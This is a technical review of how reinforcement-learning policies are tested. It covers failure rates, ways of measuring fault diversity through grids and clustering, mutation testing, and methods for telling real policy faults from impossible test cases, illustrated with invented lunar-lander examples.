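# Fault diversity and mutation-based testing of reinforcement-learning policies

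## Policies, failures and what a failure rate leaves out

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program to make a sequence of decisions by trial and error. The program acts, receives a numerical reward or penalty, and over many attempts shifts towards actions that bring higher rewards. Training produces a policy, a rule (usually a neural network) that maps what the program observes to its next action. Researchers have trained policies to drive simulated cars, keep walking robots upright and land simulated spacecraft. Before anyone relies on a policy, a tester runs it from many starting situations and counts how often it fails.

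A failure count cannot distinguish a hundred failures that share one cause from a hundred that have fifty different causes. Fault diversity is the number of different kinds of failure a test campaign exposes, by some stated measure. Mutation-based testing refers to two techniques. In the first, testers make small random changes to test cases to find new failures. In the second, they plant faults in copies of the policy to check whether the tests expose them.

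### The task, the test case and the verdict

The standard description of a policy's task is the Markov decision process. *Testing for Fault Diversity in Reinforcement Learning* (Mazouni, Spieker and colleagues, 2024) defines it by four parts: a set S of states, a set A of actions, a reward function R that assigns a number to each action in each state, and a transition function T that gives the probability of every possible next state. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action. The goal of training is to find the policy π with the largest expected sum of rewards r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …, where the discount factor γ, a number above 0 and at most 1, sets how much later rewards count.

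In the Farama Foundation's *Lunar Lander*, a small physics simulation used throughout the testing literature, the state consists of eight numbers that give the craft's position, velocity, angle and rate of spin, and whether each leg touches the ground. The policy can fire the main engine, the left thruster or the right thruster, or do nothing. Reward rises as the craft gets closer to the pad, slows down and levels out. A safe landing adds 100 points and a crash subtracts 100. Each run, or episode, begins with the craft at the top of the screen, where it gets a random push, and ends when it crashes, drifts out of view or comes to rest. The Farama Foundation's *Bipedal Walker* follows the same pattern with a two-legged robot. Its policy takes 24 numbers as input, sets the speed of four motors at the hips and knees, and loses 100 points if the robot falls.

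A test case is a starting configuration. In *Reusable Test Suites for Reinforcement Learning*, Betten, Mazouni and colleagues (2025) write it as a pair x = (s₀, key), where s₀ is the first state and the key fixes every random event in the simulator. Running policy π from x yields one trajectory, the full record of states, actions and rewards. A pass-or-fail rule, called an oracle in software testing, maps the trajectory to 0 for a pass or 1 for a failure. The test case differs from the policy's input, which is a new observation at every step. The tester sets only the start and, as Lin, Meng and Zheng (2026) stress in *Failure-Based Testing for Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, changes nothing after the policy's first action.

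Mazouni and colleagues define each lander test case by two numbers, the horizontal and vertical components of the initial push. Each walker test case lists 15 stretches of ground, each either flat, a pit, steps or a stump. That makes 4¹⁵ possible courses, a little over a billion, which is too many to run them all.

What counts as a failure depends on the oracle. Mazouni and colleagues count an episode as a failure if the lander crashes or leaves the screen. The Farama Foundation counts an episode as a solution only if it scores at least 200 points, so a safe but wasteful landing worth 150 points avoids failure under the first rule without counting as a solution under the second. *Gimitest* (Gross, Mazouni and colleagues, 2026) describes an oracle for a spacecraft with limited fuel that also counts running out of fuel as a failure. In *Evaluating Fuzz Testing for Reinforcement Learning Agents*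 (Kang, You and colleagues, 2026), a car has "crashed" if it has not climbed its hill within 200 steps. Some starting configurations make every possible policy fail, so a failure from one of them gives no information about the policy under test.

### Failures and faults

*Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) defines a failure as the event in which a system's service departs from correct service, and a fault as the "adjudged or hypothesized" cause of that event. A lander hitting the ground at speed is a failure. The fault might be that its network fires the wrong thruster whenever the craft spins fast to the left, and this one fault could produce thousands of failures, each from a slightly different push.

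The words "adjudged or hypothesized" matter because faults are hard to identify even in ordinary software. Frankl, Hamlet and colleagues (1998), in *Evaluating Testing Methods by Delivered Reliability*, point out that programmers identify a fault by the change that repaired it, that many different changes would have worked, and that two teams debugging the same program could list different faults. They prefer the term "failure region", meaning the set of failing inputs that a particular change fixes without making other inputs fail.

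A neural network has no faulty line to correct, so developers can only retrain it. *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks Through Test Case Diversity* (2021) therefore groups failing inputs that look alike and treats each group as one fault, which the paper describes as an approximation. Studies of policies also count groups of similar failures, or sometimes individual failures, as faults. Mazouni and colleagues, for instance, use "faults" as shorthand for the test cases that the policy fails.

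### The failure rate as a weighted sum

Failures are easier to count. Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018), in *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, define the failure probability of a policy as

p = E[c(X, Z)]

where X is a test case drawn from a stated distribution, Z stands for all the randomness that the tester does not control, and c equals 1 if the episode fails and 0 otherwise. The share of failures in a random sample estimates p. Kang and colleagues, who ran 1,000 random configurations on each of three policies, got 1.1% for the hill-climbing car, 1.6% for the walker and 7.2% for a simulated self-driving car.

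The expectation hides a sum. Divide the possible test cases into regions, one for each failure mode (a way of failing) and one where the policy always passes. If region k makes up a share wₖ of the distribution, and the policy fails on a share rₖ of the test cases in it, then

p = w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + … + w_K r_K

Many different sets of weights and local failure rates give the same total failure rate. Suppose two lander policies, A and B, each fail 10 of 1,000 random test cases, matching their true failure rates of exactly 1%. Policy A has one fault, which makes it crash on half of the starts with a hard push to the left, and such starts make up 2% of all starts. Policy B has ten unrelated faults, each confined to its own region with 0.2% of starts, and it crashes on half of the starts in each region.

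Suppose the policies now run somewhere with different weather, where starts in one region are ten times as common and all other starts are proportionally less common.

| Situation | Policy A, one cause | Policy B, ten causes |
|---|---|---|
| Original test distribution | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| Hard left pushes become ten times as common | 10.0% | 0.8% |
| One of B's ten regions becomes ten times as common | 1.0% | 1.9% |
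| Original distribution, after a complete repair of one fault | 0% | 0.9% |

A tester could not have predicted the jump to 10% from the 1% figure. Counting causes would also have misled the tester, because B has ten times as many as A, yet A is the dangerous policy in the second row. B still has ten places where a change of conditions could hurt it. If every landing started inside a single bad region, either policy would fail half the time. To foresee such shifts, a tester needs the individual terms of the sum, meaning where each failure mode lies, how common its region is and how often the policy fails there.

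Random testing is a slow way to get those terms. If one random test lands on a given failure mode with probability q, then T independent tests all miss it with probability (1 − q)ᵀ. For q = 0.001, 1,000 tests have a 37% chance of missing the mode, and reducing that chance to 5% takes about 3,000 tests. Each of policy B's ten modes has exactly this probability, so a run of 1,000 tests would typically reveal only six or seven of them and would rarely reveal all ten.

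Good policies can fail so rarely that random testing takes a very long time to find a failure. Uesato and colleagues trained simulated humanoids to stand without falling, and their median agent fell once in about 110,000 episodes. A 95% chance of seeing at least one fall required more than 300,000 random episodes, which was longer than the training. When they tried to rank 50 versions of the humanoid by random testing, 36 had not failed by the end and so were tied at zero failures.

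### What the failure rate is good for

The failure rate is still useful because it estimates how often the policy will fail if the world resembles the test distribution, which a list of failure kinds cannot do. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2020) treats finding a failure and estimating the probability of failure as separate tasks, and ties the estimate to acceptance and certification. The estimate also has a known margin of error. For example, ten failures in 1,000 random tests give a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.5% to 1.8% for the true rate. A count of failure kinds has no comparable margin unless the tester also models how many kinds remain unseen.

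A search that targets failures no longer gives a direct estimate of the policy's failure rate. If it produces 400 failures in 1,000 test cases, the 40% depends on the search as much as on the policy. Uesato and colleagues recovered the estimate by sampling risky starting configurations more often than the real distribution would, then scaling each failure down by the degree of oversampling. For the humanoid, this estimated the failure rate to within a factor of three, at 95% confidence, after 15,000 episodes instead of 510,000. They identified risky starts with a predictor trained on earlier, weaker versions of the same agent, and they concede that it would not be enough if the finished agent failed in quite different ways.

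Frankl and colleagues worked out when steered testing is better than random testing in a simplified case with a single failure region. The region has probability q in real use, and each steered test hits it with probability d. After T tests, and a repair if any of them hits, the expected remaining failure probability is q(1 − d)ᵀ, compared with q(1 − q)ᵀ for random testing, so steering is better only if d is larger than q. With q = 0.001 and 1,000 tests, random testing leaves 0.00037 on average. A search that hits the region five times as often leaves less than 0.00001, but one that hits it a fifth as often leaves 0.00082. With several regions, a method that finds more failures can produce a less reliable program if most of those failures would hardly ever occur in use. This is the best argument against seeking variety for its own sake. However, it assumes that every repair removes its whole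 region and breaks nothing else, which retraining a neural network does not guarantee. It also measures importance by frequency alone, so a gentle tip-over counts the same as an equally frequent high-speed crash.

### The case for varied failures

Mazouni and colleagues, by contrast, argue that a tester should look for failures that are informative and different from one another, rather than collect inputs that trigger similar car crashes. They say that varied failures help developers improve the policy and show the range of wrong decisions it can make, and that this variety can be used to measure how thoroughly the tests have exercised the policy.

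The paper does not directly test any of these hypotheses. Its experiments measure how many failures each search finds, how varied they are, and how the definition of behaviour affects both. Further experiments would be needed to show whether varied failures lead to better repairs, because retraining on one kind of crash might fix several others or bring back old ones.

The explanatory benefit is easier to accept, at least when failures are reported with their frequencies. *WorldFailBench* (2026), a benchmark for learned simulators, sorts a policy's failures into bad planning and bad execution of a sound plan, on the premise that the frequency of each type shows which capability needs work. Those frequencies are a coarse version of the terms in the weighted sum.

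The variety of failures found is a limited measure of coverage because the tester does not know how many kinds of failure the policy has. Line coverage has a known total, so a programmer who has run 80% of a program's lines knows that 20% remain.

There is a stronger case for using the variety of failures to compare testing methods. *CAFD* (Abbasishahkoo, Dadkhah and Briand, 2026), which studies image classifiers, points out that two test sets with equal numbers of failures may expose very different numbers of root causes, and calls comparisons by failure rate "highly misleading" for that reason. This is a sound objection to ranking tests by failure rate, but the rate can still be used to estimate risk. Some recent tools include a check for variety. *DreamTest* (2026), which uses a learned simulator to search for failures, groups the recorded runs by behaviour to check whether the failures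 differ or are slight variations of the same one.

### Two meanings of mutation

Mutation in the first sense, the alteration of test cases, naturally produces near-copies of a failure. A mutation operator is a rule for making a small change to a starting configuration. Mazouni and colleagues slightly change the lander's opening push, swap at least one of the walker's 15 obstacles, or, in a task where a taxi collects a passenger, move one starting coordinate by a single cell, all without changing the policy. Fuzzing repeats such changes many times and keeps the promising results to change further. When Lin and colleagues mapped the failing test cases of several policies, they found that some filled solid blocks of the input space and others were scattered as isolated points. Inside a block, a small change to a failing test case will usually give another failing test case, so a fuzzer can collect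 hundreds of failures there that all belong to one failure mode.

In the second sense of mutation, the tests stay fixed and the agent changes. The tester makes mutants, which are copies of the agent with a deliberate fault, such as a lander trained without any penalty for crashing, and runs the same test cases on the original and on each copy. If the results differ by a stated criterion, the tests have killed the mutant. The mutation score is the share of mutants killed, so a set of tests that kills 12 of 20 scores 60%. This kind of mutation measures the quality of the tests. One advantage over studying natural failures is that the tester knows what the fault is, having put it there. But the method takes a lot of computation. Abbasishahkoo and colleagues left mutation-based methods out of their comparison because every test input has to run on every mutant. For a policy, running 1,000 test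 cases on 50 mutants takes 50,000 episodes, in addition to the computation needed to train the mutants.

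## How the variety of failures is measured

To count kinds of failure, a tester needs a rule for deciding when two failures are of the same kind. Researchers use several rules, which can give very different counts for the same failures. The choice of rule can even change which of two searches is judged to have found more variety. A small invented example shows how this happens.

Suppose a lunar-lander policy fails on ten test cases. In each one, the craft starts above the centre of the pad, at position 0, touches the ground, and ends up against the edge of a crater. Each trajectory is recorded as these three positions, such as 0, 4, 8, in metres, with positive numbers to the right. The policy has three faults: it does not stop a sideways slide after touching down ("slide"), it shuts off the main engine too early ("engine"), and it overcorrects when the craft tilts ("tilt"). A real tester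 would not have the last column of this table.

| Failure | Found by | Starting push | First contact (m) | Speed at contact (m/s) | Final position (m) | Fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Search 1 | (600, 0) | 4 | 1.1 | 8 | slide |
| 2 | Search 1 | (601, 0) | 4 | 1.3 | 8 | slide |
| 3 | Search 1 | (200, −600) | 6 | 8.1 | 8 | engine |
| 4 | Search 1 | (201, −600) | 6 | 8.7 | 8 | engine |
| 5 | Search 1 | (202, −600) | 2 | 3.1 | 8 | tilt |
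| 6 | Search 1 | (203, −600) | 2 | 3.5 | 8 | tilt |
| 7 | Search 2 | (204, −600) | 4 | 1.1 | 8 | slide |
| 8 | Search 2 | (205, −600) | 4 | 1.5 | 8 | slide |
| 9 | Search 2 | (−600, 0) | −4 | 1.1 | −8 | slide |
| 10 | Search 2 | (−601, 0) | −4 | 1.1 | −8 | slide |

Search 1 found all three faults. Search 2 found only one, although it found that one on both sides of the pad.

### Unique crashes

The simplest rule, which Kang and colleagues use for their main results, counts a crash as new if either its starting configuration or its trajectory differs from those of earlier crashes. All ten failures are unique by this rule, and Search 1 leads six to four. They reason that a car may hit the same obstacle from two slightly different positions because of two different flaws, such as misjudging the distance in one case and reacting late in the other. This can happen, but the rule also counts failure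 2 as new when its push differs from failure 1's by a single unit. Where starting configurations vary continuously, almost every failing test is unique, so the score is close to a count of failures.

Such rules can badly overcount bugs in ordinary software. AFL, a widely used fuzzer, calls a crash unique if the program took a jump between two pieces of code that no earlier crash had taken, or skipped one that every earlier crash had taken. *Evaluating Fuzz Testing* (2018) matched crashes to the patches that fixed them and found that nine patches accounted for 57,142 "unique" crashes, or more than 6,000 per patch. A coarser rule, which groups crashes by the chain of function calls active at the time, reduced a typical 500 crashes per bug to about 46. But it also undercounted bugs. In five cases, the only crash that revealed a bug had the same call chain as crashes from other bugs, so a tester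 who discarded duplicates would have missed that bug.

### Filled cells and distances between end states

Mazouni and colleagues compare failures by a behaviour descriptor, a few numbers that summarise what the policy did. For the lander they use the horizontal position and vertical speed at first contact with the ground. They divide the range of these two numbers into a grid of 50 by 50 cells and count the cells that contain at least one failure. If b(f) is the descriptor of failure f and g(b) is the cell where that descriptor lies, the score is

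N = number of different values of g(b(f)) over all failures f

In the example, let contact positions range from −10 to 10 metres and speeds from 0 to 10 metres per second. The ten failures fill eight cells of a 50-by-50 grid, four cells of a 4-by-4 grid and three cells of a 2-by-2 grid. Search 1 fills six cells of the finest grid and the other search fills three. On the middle grid they fill three and two, and on the coarsest they fill the same number. The finest grid separates failures 1 and 2, which differ by only 0.2 metres per second, while the coarsest puts slides and tilts in the same cell. The choice of descriptor matters as much as the grid size. If the tester had described each landing by its final position alone, they would have counted only two kinds of failure, even with a very fine grid.

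High-dimensional grids also have so many cells that almost every failure can land in its own. *Learning from the Test* (2026) counts a policy's "distinct bugs" by dividing the starting states into a grid and counting the cells that contain bugs. It defines a bug as a starting state from which a second agent earns more reward than the policy. In a car task with a 100-cell grid, its method found 3,752 bugs on average, which filled 58 cells. For a one-legged hopping robot, 1,739 bugs filled 1,649 cells. Much of the difference comes from the robot's grid, which used five intervals per dimension. That setting gives 625 cells in four dimensions but nearly ten million in ten.

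Mazouni and colleagues add a second measure that does not depend on the descriptor. For each failure they take the distances d₁, d₂ and d₃ from its final state to the three nearest final states of other failures, and then average over all n failures:

D = (1/n) × sum over all failures of (d₁ + d₂ + d₃)/3

If the final position represents the whole final state, Search 1 scores 0 because all its landings end at the same edge. Each failure from Search 2 has one neighbour at distance 0 and two at 16 metres, an average of 10.7, so Search 2 scores much higher even though it found only one fault. The two measures also conflicted in the actual experiments with the lander. One search filled nearly three times as many failure cells as random testing, but its failures ended in states up to 30% closer together than those from random testing. Mazouni and colleagues suggest that the craft touched down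 in many different places but later hit the same edge.

The number of failures collected affects both measures, in opposite directions. If Search 2 found a near-copy of each of its four failures, every failure would have three neighbours at its own end position, and D would drop from 10.7 to 0 even though no kind of failure had been lost. The count of filled cells never falls as failures are added, so it favours the search that found more. Comparing samples of equal size is fairer. Four failures drawn at random from Search 1's six would fill an average of 3 × (1 − 1/15) = 2.8 cells of the 4-by-4 grid, where 1/15 is the chance that the draw misses both failures in a given cell. Search 2's four failures fill two cells, so Search 1's lead on this grid does not come from having found more failures.

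### Clusters and the 20% rule

In *Testing of Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents with Surrogate Models*, Biagiola and Tonella (2023) group failures with a clustering algorithm, so they do not have to choose a descriptor or a cell size. They pool the failures from all the searches being compared and represent each trajectory as a list of positions over time. K-means clustering then divides the lists into k groups by assigning each list to the nearest of k centres, moving each centre to the average of its group, and repeating until the groups stop changing.

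To choose k, they use the silhouette score. For failure i, let a be its average distance to the other members of its own cluster, and b its average distance to the members of the nearest other cluster. Then

s(i) = (b − a) / max(a, b)

A failure's silhouette score is near 1 when it sits tightly in a cluster far from the others, near 0 when it is on a border, and negative when it is closer to another cluster. Biagiola and Tonella start at k = 2 clusters and accept a larger k only if the average silhouette is at least 20% higher than the best so far, so that small random fluctuations do not add clusters. *The Pursuit of Diversity* (Bartlett, Liem and Panichella, 2025) keeps this rule but first applies principal component analysis, which replaces the original numbers with a smaller set of axes along which the data vary most. The invented trajectories vary in only two numbers, so the analysis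 can keep both axes, which leaves the distances unchanged.

With k = 2, K-means puts the eight landings that end on the right in one cluster and the two that end on the left in the other. The average silhouette is 0.92. With k = 4, it separates the four contact positions, and the score reaches 1.00, the highest possible. But 1.00 is only 8% more than 0.92, short of the 20% improvement the rule requires, so the rule keeps two clusters and leaves all three faults on the right in one of them. The rule keeps two clusters whenever they score above 1/1.2, or about 0.83, because a silhouette cannot exceed 1 and so no larger number of clusters could score 20% higher. It can therefore miss any amount of variety within two groups of failures that lie far apart.

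A search's score also depends on whether the tester pools failures from different searches before clustering them. In the pooled set, Search 1 fills one cluster and Search 2 fills two. If the tester clusters each search's failures separately, Search 2 still has two clusters, but Search 1 has three, because its silhouette rises from 0.67 at k = 2 to 1.00 at k = 3. Search 1's failures are the same in both cases, and its score falls from three to one only because another search found something far from them.

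Biagiola and Tonella compute two scores from the pooled clusters. Coverage is the share of the k clusters that contain at least one failure from the search. Entropy measures how evenly the search's failures are spread over the clusters. If Fᵢ of them are in cluster i, then

ηᵢ = Fᵢ / (F₁ + F₂ + … + F_k)

H = −(η₁ log₂ η₁ + η₂ log₂ η₂ + … + η_k log₂ η_k)

normalised H = H / log₂ k

An empty cluster contributes zero to the entropy. The paper's formula lacks the minus sign, but its text gives the maximum as log₂ k, which is correct only with the minus sign. Normalised entropy is 0 when all the failures are in one cluster and 1 when every cluster has an equal share. It does not depend on how far apart the clusters are, and it drops if a search fills every cluster evenly and then finds many more failures of one kind.

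| Measure | All ten | Search 1 | Search 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unique crashes | 10 | 6 | 4 |
| Filled cells, 50 by 50 | 8 | 6 | 3 |
| Filled cells, 4 by 4 | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Filled cells, 2 by 2 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Distance between end states (m) | 2.1 | 0 | 10.7 |
| Trajectory clusters filled, pooled, k = 2 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Entropy over these two clusters | 0.72 | 0 | 1.00 |
| Trajectory clusters filled, pooled, k = 4 | 4 | 3 | 2 |
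| Entropy over these four clusters | 0.96 | 0.79 | 0.50 |
| Trajectory clusters, each search separately | – | 3 | 2 |
| Faults | 3 | 3 | 1 |

Search 2 scores better on both cluster measures at k = 2, and Search 1 does at k = 4. *DreamTest* found a similar reversal in real data by comparing methods at every k from 2 to 40. In a driving simulator, several rival methods covered more clusters than its own method when k was small, but its own covered the most when k was large.

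Methods that do not fix k in advance need another setting. *Learning from the Test* merges the most similar trajectories step by step and stops at a chosen distance, expressed as a fraction of the largest merging distance. At fractions of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, the hopping robot's bugs fell into about 1,030, 94 and 57 patterns, and those of a two-link pendulum into 279, 131 and 55. The robot appears to have far more patterns than the pendulum at 0.1, fewer at 0.2, and about as many at 0.3.

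Episodes of different lengths cause a further distortion. K-means needs lists of equal length, so Biagiola and Tonella pad the shorter ones with zeros. Their simulated humanoid stands with its body at a height of about 1.4. If one robot falls 100 steps later than another, the padding alone puts their trajectories about 1.4 × √100 = 14 apart. Two robots that both fall at step 200, but whose heights differ by 0.2 at every step, are only 0.2 × √200 = 2.8 apart. The clusters may therefore group falls mainly by when they happened. *Learning from the Test* avoids padding by using dynamic time warping, which stretches or compresses one trajectory in time to match another, although this can hide important differences in timing.

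### When a score of two is the minimum

The silhouette compares a cluster with its nearest neighbour, so it is undefined for a single cluster. A search for the best number of clusters, k, that starts at two cannot return k = 1, even if all the failures form a single group. A reported k of two may therefore mean two real groups, one group split in half, or two distant groups that each contain many kinds of failure.

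In Biagiola and Tonella's parking task, for example, an earlier sampling method found an average of 13 failures per run, with an input coverage of exactly 50% and an entropy of exactly zero. Zero entropy means that all the failures in each run were in one cluster, and since that cluster was half of the total, there were only two. One of their own searches achieved 100% coverage, so it reached both. The second cluster may well be a separate kind of starting configuration, but the score does not establish that, because the procedure would have returned at least two clusters regardless.

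Kang and colleagues use the same 20% rule, and 20 of the 36 diversity scores in their comparison are exactly 2.0, the lowest score reported, with no variation over five runs. All six methods score 2.0 for the trajectories of the hill-climbing car. Their definition leaves open whether they cluster each method's crashes separately or pool them. If they cluster them separately, two is the minimum possible score, and a tie at two carries almost no information. They nevertheless conclude from a score of 2.0 that the crashes one fuzzer found in a driving simulator are "highly similar". That conclusion does not follow from the score, because the eight right-hand landings in the example share one of the two clusters but come from three faults.

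A researcher could show whether the failures form distinct groups by publishing the silhouette values with the cluster counts and using a test that can return a single cluster. One such test, the gap statistic, compares how tightly the data cluster with how tightly random data without groups would.

Small samples also limit the scores. Bartlett and colleagues report a median of one kind of failure for a simulated humanoid, but their typical run on it found only one or two failures, so the score could not have been much higher.

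### Variety of starts and variety of behaviour

The clusters so far group trajectories and so measure output diversity. Clustering the starting configurations in the same way measures input diversity. In the example, the ten pushes form three clusters, because the silhouette rises from 0.77 at k = 2 to over 0.99 at k = 3, an increase of 29%. Each search finds failures in two of the three. The largest cluster contains failures 3 to 8, which involve all three faults but start from nearly identical pushes. Failures 1 and 7 start from very different pushes but follow the same trajectory.

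A fuzzer can also find failures that are diverse in their inputs but not in their outputs, or the reverse. On the walking robot, the crashes found by one of the fuzzers that Kang and colleagues tested formed an average of eight input clusters and two output clusters, while another fuzzer's crashes formed two input clusters and sixteen output clusters. (Two may again be the minimum number of clusters.) Input diversity is useful to an operator who wants to know which conditions to avoid. A developer looking for wrong decisions has more use for output diversity, because it describes what the policy did.

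Input diversity takes less computation to use during a search because the tester can calculate it before running the policy. It becomes hard to interpret when a starting configuration has many dimensions. Lin and colleagues left the humanoid out when they mapped where failures occur because its starting configuration has 47 dimensions, too many for a limited number of evenly spaced tests to reveal the shape of a region.

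### Whether clusters match causes

Developers care about clusters mainly because each might correspond to a fault they could fix. To check this on the walking robot, Kang and colleagues took two crashes from each of two trajectory clusters and drew heatmaps of how much each input to the policy contributed to its decision at each step. Both crashes from the first cluster were forward falls that began with unstable footing at low speed. In both crashes from the second, the robot leaned back, failed to recover its support and fell backward. They conclude that different clusters correspond to different root causes, but then say more cautiously that the clusters reflect the diversity of crashes "to some degree".

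The check can support only the cautious version. If only 22% of the first cluster were forward falls, two crashes drawn from it at random would still both be forward falls about 5% of the time, so two matching examples cannot rule out a very mixed cluster. To show at the usual 95% confidence level that at least 90% of a cluster are forward falls, a tester would need to draw 29 crashes at random and find that all of them were forward falls. Kang and colleagues describe their four examples as a subset sampled for clear visualisation, and do not say that they drew them at random.

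The check is also partly circular, because the clustering algorithm grouped the crashes by trajectory, and a robot that falls forward follows a different trajectory from one that falls backward. The heatmaps add some independent information by showing which inputs influenced the policy, but they still describe its behaviour. A single fault, such as misjudging when a foot has touched the ground, could tip the robot forward on one obstacle and backward on another.

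Lin and colleagues found that policies trained by different algorithms failed in similar blocks of starting configurations on the same task. A cluster of failures may therefore mark a hard part of the task, where several policies fail for different reasons, and developers might need a different repair for each policy.

To validate a diversity measure, researchers need failures whose faults they already know. *Evaluating Fuzz Testing* (2018) used patches to identify such faults in ordinary software, and the common measures did badly. *The Art, Science, and Engineering of Fuzzing* (2018), a survey, noted that to its authors' knowledge no one had directly tested the assumption that crashes with similar function calls come from similar bugs. For image classifiers, *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks Through Test Case Diversity* tests how well its clusters estimate faults, and *Supporting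 Safety Analysis of Image-processing DNNs through Clustering-based Approaches* (2023) compares 99 ways of grouping misread images by root cause. This is easier with images because an engineer can look through a cluster and see what its members have in common. Neither study shows how well the clusters would work for trajectories.

*Dynasto* (2026), a method for testing automated driving, sets its threshold for duplicate failures using about 100 scenarios that people had selected as similar or distinct. Basing the threshold on human judgement of similarity is better than choosing it arbitrarily, but the measure still does not directly identify faults. *DreamTest* acknowledges that its clusters are only proxies for distinct faults and root causes.

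None of these studies compares a diversity score for a reinforcement-learning policy with a known list of that policy's faults. Mutants would make this comparison possible. A tester could pool the failures of several mutants and check whether the clusters separate them by fault. The tester would first have to remove failures that the unaltered agent shares, since the planted faults did not cause them.

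## Telling a policy's faults from impossible tests

No policy can pass some test cases, such as one in which a lander starts a few metres up and falling fast. These cases may be rare in a random sample, but a search for failures tends to collect them.

Suppose a fuzzer begins with two failing test cases. One is impossible, and so are its near neighbours. The other reveals a real fault, in a region where the policy fails half the time. In every round, the fuzzer makes one slightly altered copy of each test case in its pool and adds the copies that fail. All the copies of impossible cases fail, so their number doubles each round, while the number of cases that reveal the fault grows by half. After ten rounds, the pool contains 1,024 impossible cases and about 58 that reveal the fault.

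Rewarding variety does not separate a policy's faults from impossible tests. Landers that no policy could save still hit the ground in different places and at different speeds if their initial pushes differ, so a grid of contact positions and speeds counts them as many kinds of failure. A search that favours unfamiliar starts may also move towards the extremes of the allowed range, where impossible cases are more likely.

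Steinmetz, Fiser and colleagues (2022), in *Debugging a Policy*, give evidence of such inflation from AI planning, a field that studies tasks with exactly specified rules. They generated test states by random walks and ran neural-network policies from them. In one task, a worker has to collect spanners along a one-way path and cannot go back for a missed one. The policy failed from about 140 of 143 test states on average, but none of the states it failed from had a solution. When the researchers steered the walks towards states where the policy did badly, the share of avoidable failures in the pool of test states rose from 8.5% to 64.4% in a block-stacking puzzle that is always solvable, but fell from 5.9% to 1.1% in a variant with dead ends.

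The problem also affects simulated control. In *Metamorphic Relations via Relaxations*, Eniser, Gros and colleagues (2022) found that at least half of a lunar-lander policy's failures were unavoidable. Their test states came from random walks of up to 25 steps, which can put the craft in a position it cannot recover from. The share of unavoidable failures may therefore be lower when a tester varies only the opening push.

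Testers who try to exclude impossible cases by hand can easily misjudge which cases are impossible. Kang and colleagues fixed the starting speed of their hill-climbing car to avoid starts they considered invalid, such as standing still at the bottom of the valley. But the standard version of the task starts the car at rest near the bottom, and well-trained policies regularly get it up the hill.

### Confirming that a failure was avoidable

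Steinmetz and colleagues compare V^π(s), the value that policy π achieves from state s, with V*(s), the best value that any policy could achieve. They call s a bug if

|V^π(s) − V*(s)| > 0

When the tester cares only about failure, a run scores 1 if it avoids failure and 0 if it does not. A bug is then a state from which this policy scores 0 and another policy would score 1. Calculating V* means solving the task optimally, which is usually infeasible for the tasks people train policies to do.

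Estimates of V* are easier to get, but most of them do not help. Suppose the policy takes a route of length 12, and a quick calculation shows that no route can be shorter than 7. This does not establish a bug, because the shortest real route may also have length 12. Finding a real route of length 10 would establish one. Steinmetz and colleagues prove that, in general, a tester can use upper and lower bounds to confirm a bug only by finding a better solution than the policy's, even if the tester also compares the state with another one. Methods differ mainly in where they get this better solution.

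One method uses the policy itself to check whether a failure was avoidable. It tries every sequence of up to two actions from the failing state, then lets the policy continue from there. If the policy now reaches the goal, the original failure was avoidable. In six tasks where every state has a solution, the method confirmed between 20% and 98% of the failures as avoidable, so a failure it does not confirm may still be the policy's fault.

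### Comparing a test with an easier version

Eniser and colleagues use a policy's success on a harder test to show that an easier one can be passed. Their method adapts metamorphic testing, which checks whether the outputs for two related inputs are consistent when the right output is unknown. They call test case t a relaxation of s if, for any policy that succeeds from s, some policy succeeds from t under the same random events. If a policy passes s but fails the easier t, it has a bug at t.

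The argument also works for probabilities. Let P_π(s) be the probability that policy π fails from s, and P*(s) the lowest failure probability that any policy could achieve. If t is easier than s and the policy fails more often on t, then

P*(t) ≤ P*(s) ≤ P_π(s) < P_π(t)

so some other policy would fail less often on t.

In their driving task, a car has to get through traffic on a two-lane road. Removing a car ahead makes the test easier, and adding one at a safe distance makes it harder. For each test state, their program tries up to 500 harder versions and reports a bug if the policy fails less often on any of them than on the original. It confirmed an average of 553 of the 589 bugs that an exact calculation found, or 94%. They could do the exact calculation only for this task.

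A version of the check that needs less computation fixes all random events and runs each test once. This can wrongly report a bug when a decision that is right on average causes a crash in one particular pattern of traffic. On the lander, however, 98% of the bugs found this way were confirmed in repeated runs with different random events.

Gross and colleagues used their testing tool, Gimitest, to apply the method to CartPole, a task in which a cart moves left and right to balance a pole. They made a test easier by starting the pole closer to vertical. If the policy balances a pole that starts at 8 degrees from vertical but drops one that starts at 3 degrees, with everything else the same, it has a bug. They found over 100 such bugs but do not report how many pairs of tests they ran, so the number does not show how common the problem is.

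Starting the pole closer to upright can also make the task harder. If the pole leans left but is swinging quickly to the right, a smaller lean gives the cart less time to catch it. The CartPole bugs are probably real, since a good policy can usually balance a nearly upright pole, but the relaxation rule alone does not guarantee that they are.

Whoever designs the relaxations has to consider such details for every new task and keep the changes small, because a policy that fails a test will probably fail a much harder one too. *Automatic Metamorphic Test Oracles for Action-Policy Testing*, by Eisenhut, Torralba and colleagues (2023), automates the design for planning tasks by finding pairs of states where every move from one has a counterpart from the other. The method requires a formal description of the rules, which a physics simulator does not normally provide.

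The method also finds bugs only in inconsistent policies. A policy that failed every test would have no bugs by this measure, because it would never pass a harder version. In the solid blocks of failures that Lin and colleagues mapped, a failing test surrounded by other failures has few nearby successes to compare with, so the method may find only the edges of a large fault.

### Finding the decision at fault

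A confirmed bug shows that the policy went wrong somewhere after state s. If a car turns a corner and 27 steps later accelerates into a wall, every state along the way is a bug, because another policy could have avoided the wall from any of them.

Jain, Sherbakov and colleagues (2025), in *Policy Safety Testing in Non-Deterministic Planning*, look for the decision after which no policy could guarantee avoiding failure. They call a state safe if some policy can avoid failure from it whatever random events follow. A fault is a pair (s, π(s)), a state and the policy's action there, such that s is safe but the action can lead to an unsafe state. Each fault is a single decision, so one defect in the policy, such as a habit of braking late, could cause thousands of faults.

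Their procedure first searches for a failing run. It follows the policy from a random start and, where chance could lead to several next states, looks ahead and picks the one that seems closest to failure. It then works backwards from the failure and checks whether each state was safe.

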